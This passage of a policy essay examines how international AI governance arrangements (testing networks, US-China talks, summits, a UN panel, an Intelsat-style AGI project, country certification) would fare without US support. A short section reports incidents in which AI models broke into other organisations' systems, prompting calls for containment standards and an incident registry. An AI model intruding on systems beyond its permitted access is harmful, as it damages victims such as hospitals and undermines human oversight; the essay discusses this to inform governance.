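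Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi spoke more generally about keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese account summarised in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The two statements are compatible, but the summary of Xi's remarks doesn't include the specific military promise Bessent described. Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

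The dialogue has survived at least one dispute. On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China threatened countermeasures, but the leaders still met three days later and preparations for the dialogue continued. Both governments seem to have thought that talking about accidents was useful even while they disputed access to the technology.

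A breakdown in the trade talks over tariffs could still interrupt the AI dialogue, because the same officials lead both. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Sharing officials gives the AI dialogue senior leadership and regular opportunities to meet, but a separate office with its own technical staff would be less exposed to trade disputes.

### Summits without American agreement

The AI summits need less from Washington. Britain hosted the first, and South Korea, France and India have hosted the main ones since. The United States can affect the results by withholding its signature or keeping its companies away, but other governments can send invitations and agree on a statement without it.

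The Paris AI summit in February 2025 tested this dependence on Washington. About 60 governments, including China, India and France, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. Britain said the statement didn't deal adequately with global governance and national security, so it wasn't simply following Washington.

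A year later, in New Delhi, the United States joined more than 80 other governments, including China, in a declaration that relied on voluntary cooperation. Its delegation made clear that Washington still rejected global governance of AI. The summits had continued after the United States refused to sign the earlier declaration, and now it had signed again, but its position had changed less than its signature might suggest.

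This is stronger evidence that other governments can convene talks without the United States than that they can control AI without it. The Paris signatories could do without the United States partly because their statement required so little of them. An agreement to limit the training of dangerous models would be far less useful if the country with most of the leading laboratories stayed out, however many other governments signed.

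### The United Nations panel

The United Nations has created two AI bodies that Washington doesn't lead. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's job is to assess existing research, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate, and the Dialogue is a regular meeting where governments and others discuss policy.

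American opposition became clearer soon afterwards. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to centralise control of AI. The following February the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

The panel can do much of its work without the American government's help because its members assess published research and don't need to run every model themselves. It also has some American expertise, since two American academics were among the 40 people appointed. In a long American boycott, the panel would lose money, private information about unreleased models and influence over what the United States does.

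China has encouraged the UN's role while negotiating directly with Washington. In September 2026 its foreign ministry welcomed the bilateral dialogue and again called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. When the US refuses to lead at the UN, China has more room to do so, but the 117 votes don't show that those governments wanted Chinese leadership.

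### Withdrawal while America is still strong

The table compares what each arrangement needs with what happened when Washington became less cooperative.

| Arrangement | What it most needs from the United States | American pullback | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing network | Expertise and participation | Little direct evidence of one, though Britain took over coordination | Members still compare methods |
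| British pre-release tests | Companies' models and Washington's tolerance | Request to withhold new models | One known model withheld, then a promise of restored access after lobbying |
| Pax Silica | Leadership, chips and some money | None so far | More members, but no binding rules |
| Dialogue with China | Participation and information about incidents | None since September, despite tighter chip controls | One session held and another planned |
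| AI summits | Support for rules that affect American companies | Refusal to sign in Paris | Summits continued and the United States signed a voluntary text in New Delhi |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Money, information and compliance | Votes and speeches against them | Other governments went ahead |

These cases test what happens when a leader withdraws, because the United States still had most of what its partners wanted. Decline would have different effects. Suppose Britain wants to test the world's ten most capable models each year. At first, eight come from American companies and two from other countries. After American decline, five come from American companies and five from other countries.

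| Situation | Models Britain can test if other countries give it access | Models it can test if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| United States strong and friendly | 10 | 8 |
| United States strong, but withdraws access | 2 | 0 |
| United States weaker, but friendly | 10 | 5 |
| United States weaker and withdraws access | 5 | 0 |

The events of September 2026 resembled a partial move from the first row to the second. They provide little evidence about the third row, in which Washington would still be willing to help but couldn't give Britain access to half of the most important models. If other countries cooperated, American decline wouldn't harm the testing and would make a later American withdrawal less damaging. If they refused, Britain would lack access that even a friendly United States couldn't provide.

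Restoring access would also work differently. Britain got its access back within weeks because the Trump administration could change its mind and the American companies still had the models. After an American decline, Narayan could lobby the White House just as successfully and still have to persuade a laboratory in Hangzhou to let his testers in.

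## Which designs would make an AI regime less dependent on the United States?

Sharing the work among several governments from the start can fairly easily reduce an AI regime's dependence on American money and organisation. But a regime that needs American models and chips still has to give the United States a reason to take part. Rules that share control can help a regime outlast American predominance, but they also make joining less attractive to the United States while it is still strong.

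### Money, staff and the chair

If a member that pays a share *s* of the budget leaves, the others must raise their contributions by *s*/(1 − *s*) to make up the loss. They would have to pay 150% more after losing a member that paid 60%, but only a third more after losing one that paid 25%. A regime could therefore cap every member's share at 25% and keep a reserve. With a yearly budget of 100, a reserve of 50 would cover the loss of a member at the cap for two years. But the other members would have to pay more from the beginning, and every large contributor would want a say in the budget.

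Several governments could afford to share the cost of testing. In 2023, Britain promised its institute £100 million over two years, which is less than major AI laboratories spend in a week, according to Chatham House, a British think tank.

Members could also divide the technical work so that at least two countries can do each part. One institute might lead on tests for hacking while another repeats a fifth of them. If the lead institute withdrew, the other would still have the methods and some trained staff. If the hacking tests took 100 specialists, the backup might take about 20 more, and these specialists are scarce. Each extra institute also gives spies another place to look for a laboratory's secrets.

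Rotating the chair is the easiest change. The ten members of the AI testing network could each coordinate it for a year, so a hostile or distracted government would hold the post for only one year in ten. Some members have small institutes that might struggle with the job, and the network would lose experience at every handover unless it kept a few permanent staff.

### Access without asking each time

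None of this would have helped the British testers in September 2026, when Washington asked companies to withhold their new models. To protect testers in that situation, a regime needs access that doesn't depend on a new decision for each model.

One option is for Washington to promise other governments access to new American models by a deadline. It could have 30 days to examine each model and repair its own systems, after which the developer would automatically give the model to partner countries' testers. This would protect the security interest that American officials cited while limiting the delay. But Washington could still break the promise, and would be most tempted to do so with the most dangerous models.

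A government could instead bar a company from selling a model until government testers had examined it. The company would accept this only if the market were worth more than the delays and security precautions would cost. The law would also affect only models that the company wanted to sell in that country. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a British law of this kind wouldn't have given British testers access to it.

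The agreement must also cover what testers may do with their findings, because a tester who finds a serious danger but can't warn other governments is of little use to an international regime. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to restrict how outside evaluators used the information they gathered, weeks after the companies joined a voluntary scheme to give evaluators access.

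If the United States lost its lead in models, the regime would need similar guarantees from other countries' laboratories. Chatham House thinks China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Testers can learn a good deal by questioning a model without seeing its weights, and China might find that kind of access easier to accept.

### Treaties, reviews and exits

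A treaty would make it harder for a new administration to abandon a regime through neglect. But the United States can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting support it, and ratification wouldn't necessarily stop a determined president from leaving. Trump's withdrawal order of January 2026 covered several treaty organisations. An informal agreement is faster to reach, and members can make it more durable by writing its rules into their own laws.

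A private body is another option. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States gave up its role in ICANN, the non-profit corporation that manages internet domain names. An American agency had originally appointed ICANN's board. When Washington decided to end the connection, new rules made the board accountable to the internet's "stakeholders", and ICANN carried on. This is encouraging evidence that an institution can survive a planned American exit, but Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that AI raises much broader policy questions and needs more involvement from governments.

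Some rules can adjust to a shift in power without a new negotiation. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, note that the International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the ten countries that the outgoing board considers most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI body with a similar rule could give a rising country a seat before that country became dissatisfied enough to found a rival body. The members would probably argue about how to measure progress in AI, since even the measured gap between American and Chinese models depends on the method.

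An agreement can also prepare for a member's departure. It might require a year's notice, continued access to models during that year, and permission for the others to keep using shared tests. These terms would give the remaining members time to find replacements, but a government that worries about being unable to leave quickly may decide not to join. They would also do little to protect chip supply, because building a replacement for Nvidia would take longer than any realistic notice period.

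### An Intelsat for advanced AI

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that Intelsat, where members' votes depended on how much they used the satellites, is a promising model if governments build AGI together. They don't claim that governments should. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

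MacAskill developed the idea into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), though he calls it work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay one or more companies to develop AGI for them. Members would need the project's approval to train a model outside it with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations. Countries that stayed out but respected this limit would receive a share of the profits and access to some models. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries that stayed out and did not respect it.

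The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would be for countries that respected the training limit, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to ownership. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

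The vote shares may restrain Washington less than they seem to, because companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and countries outside the project didn't vote either, the United States would have 52 of the 67 percentage points that carry votes, or 78%, and would meet the two-thirds requirement by itself. Other countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points to prevent this. Otherwise, the only restraint on Washington would be the requirement for the founders' separate approval, which MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out.

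He also proposes physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and each founder's leaders could shut down the data centres with a switch. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that six would have to agree to unlock them. These measures address the danger that Washington might seize the project, but they would let one founder shut it down over an unrelated quarrel, and the weights might still be open to theft while a data centre was running the model. A commenter on the forum thread *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, "if not impossible", for a multilateral project to stop the technology from spreading.

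The project would adjust slowly to American decline. MacAskill proposes that members negotiate permanent rules within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Until then, the United States could keep 52% ownership even if its share of the world's computing power fell to 30%. Shares based on use or new investment would adjust sooner. They would also give a declining United States a reason to keep paying, because it would lose votes if it stopped.

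### Would the leader agree to share control?

The founders of Intelsat dealt with a similar problem by postponing it. According to Forethought, all sides expected American technological dominance to fade. American negotiators expected to accept less favourable permanent rules in exchange for strong control at first.

Sharing control of a joint project can appeal to a leader that expects to decline. Suppose the leader would gain 60 by working alone in the first decade but only 20 in the second, when it is weaker. If it kept permanent control of a joint project, its partners would leave once it weakened. Sharing control would reduce its gains at first but allow the project to survive.

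| Arrangement | Leader's gain in the first decade | Gain in the second | Total | Total if the second decade counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader works alone | 60 | 20 | 80 | 70 |
| Leader keeps control permanently | 70 | 20 | 90 | 80 |
| Members share control from the start | 50 | 45 | 95 | 72.5 |
| Leader hands over control after ten years | 70 | 45 | 115 | 92.5 |

The delayed handover works best for both a patient government and one that cares half as much about the second decade. The patient government would rather share control from the start than keep it permanently, while the other has the opposite preference.

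A leader that expects to stay dominant would reject the handover, which is worth only 115. It could gain 120 by working alone, 60 in each decade, and 140 by controlling a project that its partners had no reason to leave. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control if its lead is growing. American officials who expect AI to increase their country's power therefore have the least reason to accept limits.

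The partners also have to believe the handover will happen. A leader that is still strong after ten years may prefer to keep gaining 70 a decade rather than accept 45. Forethought reports that American negotiators tried to extend Intelsat's interim rules for as long as possible. But they needed foreign ground stations, so they had a reason not to alienate their partners.

In AI, American allies have comparable leverage through Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories. Forethought thinks this makes the United States more dependent on allies than it was in satellites, but notes that the dependence could end if the United States developed its own chip industry or already had enough chips. A handover date is therefore more credible if it comes while the United States still needs its allies' machines and factories.

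MacAskill lists other reasons for the United States to join, including shared costs, foreign researchers and priority access to scarce chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or close their markets. He admits that many such threats seem far-fetched today but thinks they would be more plausible if governments believed that AGI was close. He also argues that the threats needn't be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States. Such light requirements make American membership more likely, but they also give the other members less protection from the United States.

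### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether each country's laws and regulators met shared standards. Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators but doesn't ground planes. If the American aviation authority finds that a country falls short of the organization's standards, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related rules, so airlines would still have reason to meet the standards if American enforcement weakened.

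A few countries could start certification without a treaty giving the organisation special powers. National regulators would inspect the companies, which should reassure governments that fear losing commercial secrets. However, a regulator might be lenient with its own country's leading company, so the organisation would have to check how well the rules worked in practice.

Members could make certification conditional on enforcing the trade restrictions, so that governments don't leave enforcement to each other. Enforcement would then continue unless members agreed to stop it. Trager and colleagues warn that a key state's exit could still set off a cascade of departures. If members lost a large market by enforcing the rules against that state, some might leave too, which would make enforcement less worthwhile for the rest.

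Without the United States, the plan would be very hard on its members today. The rest of the world accounts for about 74% of world GDP, so if all of it joined, American companies would have a strong incentive to comply. But members would lose access to many of the best models and, if the United States retaliated, to new American chips. Such a ban would harm members less if the United States were weaker, because other suppliers would be closer to the frontier. A regime without China could begin among allies, though any member that depended on Chinese models would have to replace them.

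Certification would leave out military AI. Trager and colleagues exclude it because they expect agreement on civilian systems to be easier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it covers, and that governments often don't publish the rules that apply instead. A country could therefore meet every civilian standard while its army used a model that no outsider had examined.

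### Institutions for different jobs

A regime doesn't have to combine every function in one organisation. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four types:

- a commission that assesses the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks
- a governance organisation that sets standards and may check compliance
- a collaborative that gives more countries access to advanced AI
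- a safety project that brings researchers together to make AI less dangerous

The commission depends least on Washington. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) already does similar work under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel. The panel gives only technical feedback and does not endorse policies, which probably makes it easier for rival governments to take part.

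The safety project is more vulnerable to losing American help. Ho and colleagues expect it to have trouble getting enough access to models, and without that help it would have to rely mainly on open-weight ones. The collaborative could also distribute open models, many of them Chinese, although some of the technology it shared might have military uses.

In an October 2026 letter, scientists from 34 countries called for a body that would combine containment standards with a registry of serious security failures, and would eventually make the registry public. CNA reports that they want developers to begin by keeping models capable of cyberattacks isolated from outside networks, under independent oversight. The letter followed several incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems.

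Washington could do a lot to weaken the registry by telling American companies not to report. The registry would be less dependent on the United States if it also took reports from victims. If an American model entered a Dutch hospital's network, the hospital could report it without permission from Washington or the developer. But victims won't always know which model was responsible, and the developer's records would usually show more about what went wrong.

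Critics doubt that a new body is necessary. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, says the EU's AI Act is sufficient to deal with such risks. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who didn't sign the letter, blames the incidents mainly on poor engineering. The letter partly supports his view, since it describes some of them as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Companies could fix such lapses without waiting for governments to create a new body.

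Governments could also start with national authorities. Fortune (2024) describes an earlier letter in which scientists wanted each country to set up an authority for AI incidents. These authorities would cooperate at first, and governments would create an international body later. This approach is less ambitious, but each country would still have a working authority if the international body failed or was never created.

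### Agreements among middle powers

Middle powers such as Britain, Japan, Canada and India have considerable resources but are far behind the United States and China in AI. They could test open models together, share a reserve of computing power, or agree on common conditions for selling models.

Countries would have more influence over companies if they pooled their markets. In the earlier example, a company wouldn't pay 2 for testing to enter a market worth 1. If five such countries required the same test and accepted one another's results, the company could pay 2 once to enter markets worth 5. Their agreement would have to prevent each government from quietly exempting the company.

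MacAskill wants a small group of democracies to form a coalition before negotiating with Washington, because they could then do more to check American power. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc over Intelsat, which Forethought thinks also saved time. But the United States insisted on bringing in Japan, Canada and Australia as a counterweight. It could try to divide a modern coalition by offering some members better access to chips.

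Fear of losing access may stop the coalition from forming. Chatham House says middle powers have become less interested in strict governance because they worry about being left without frontier technology. They might find it easier to start with shared testing, which threatens no American interest, and add sales conditions once they have alternatives.

The table compares how the main proposals would fare without the support of the two leading powers.

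| Proposal | With a weaker US | Without the US | Without China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert commission | Yes | Yes, mostly from published evidence | Yes, but it would be less representative |
| Intelsat for AGI | Yes, if the members can revise the votes | Not as designed | Perhaps, but a race is more likely |
| Certification of countries | Yes, if other leading states join | At a high cost to the members | Among allies only |
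| Access collaborative | Yes | Yes, using open models | Yes, using other countries' models |
| Safety project | Yes, with access to other countries' models | Mainly on open models | Yes, but it would study fewer Chinese systems |
| Scientists' incident body | Yes | In part, using victims' reports | In part |
| Middle-power agreement | Yes, with more bargaining power | Yes, for testing and rules in members' own markets | Yes, but Chinese open models would still be useful |

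### Who should be there at the start?

The best argument for starting with American leadership is that it could produce results quickly. Intelsat's interim agreement came two years after the American law that launched the project. Washington kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, partly because it feared Soviet delays and expected developing countries to demand equal votes. With AI, Washington also has legal authority over many of the leading laboratories and the main chip designer, so it could enforce some rules that other governments could only request. But an American exit would do the most damage to a regime designed entirely around American enforcement.

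If a regime started with broad membership, more countries would help write its rules and have less reason to reject them as American. Including China could also reduce the pressure on China and the United States to race. Kerry and colleagues think limits on military AI have to begin with an agreement between the two countries, because no broader consensus is possible without one.

Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked in September 2025 for enforceable international limits on AI by the end of 2026. Transformer expected American opposition to make this difficult. The Trump administration had complained that many international efforts promoted burdensome regulations or reflected the influence of Chinese companies.

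A broad negotiation could also produce weak rules. Chatham House warns that the UN's search for consensus tends to reduce agreements to what the least willing government will accept. It thinks neither the United States nor China will accept enforceable terms now, and that serious cooperation may come only after a crisis. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start while wider talks continue. If those talks failed, the group would still have its own agreement, and knowing this might make reluctant countries more willing to compromise.

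Kerry and colleagues prefer many overlapping bodies to any single organisation, because different groups could try different methods and some could continue when others failed. They compare this to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection breaks. If three bodies each had a 30% chance of failing in the next decade, and their failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 2.7%.

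However, duplication is hard on small governments, which can't send experts to every meeting. Companies may also play the bodies against one another and follow whichever has the weakest rules. The bodies may also fail together, since three institutes that need permission from the same American company could all lose access on the same day. Overlap gives more protection if one institute works on open models, another has an agreement with a laboratory outside the United States, and the incident registry takes reports from victims.
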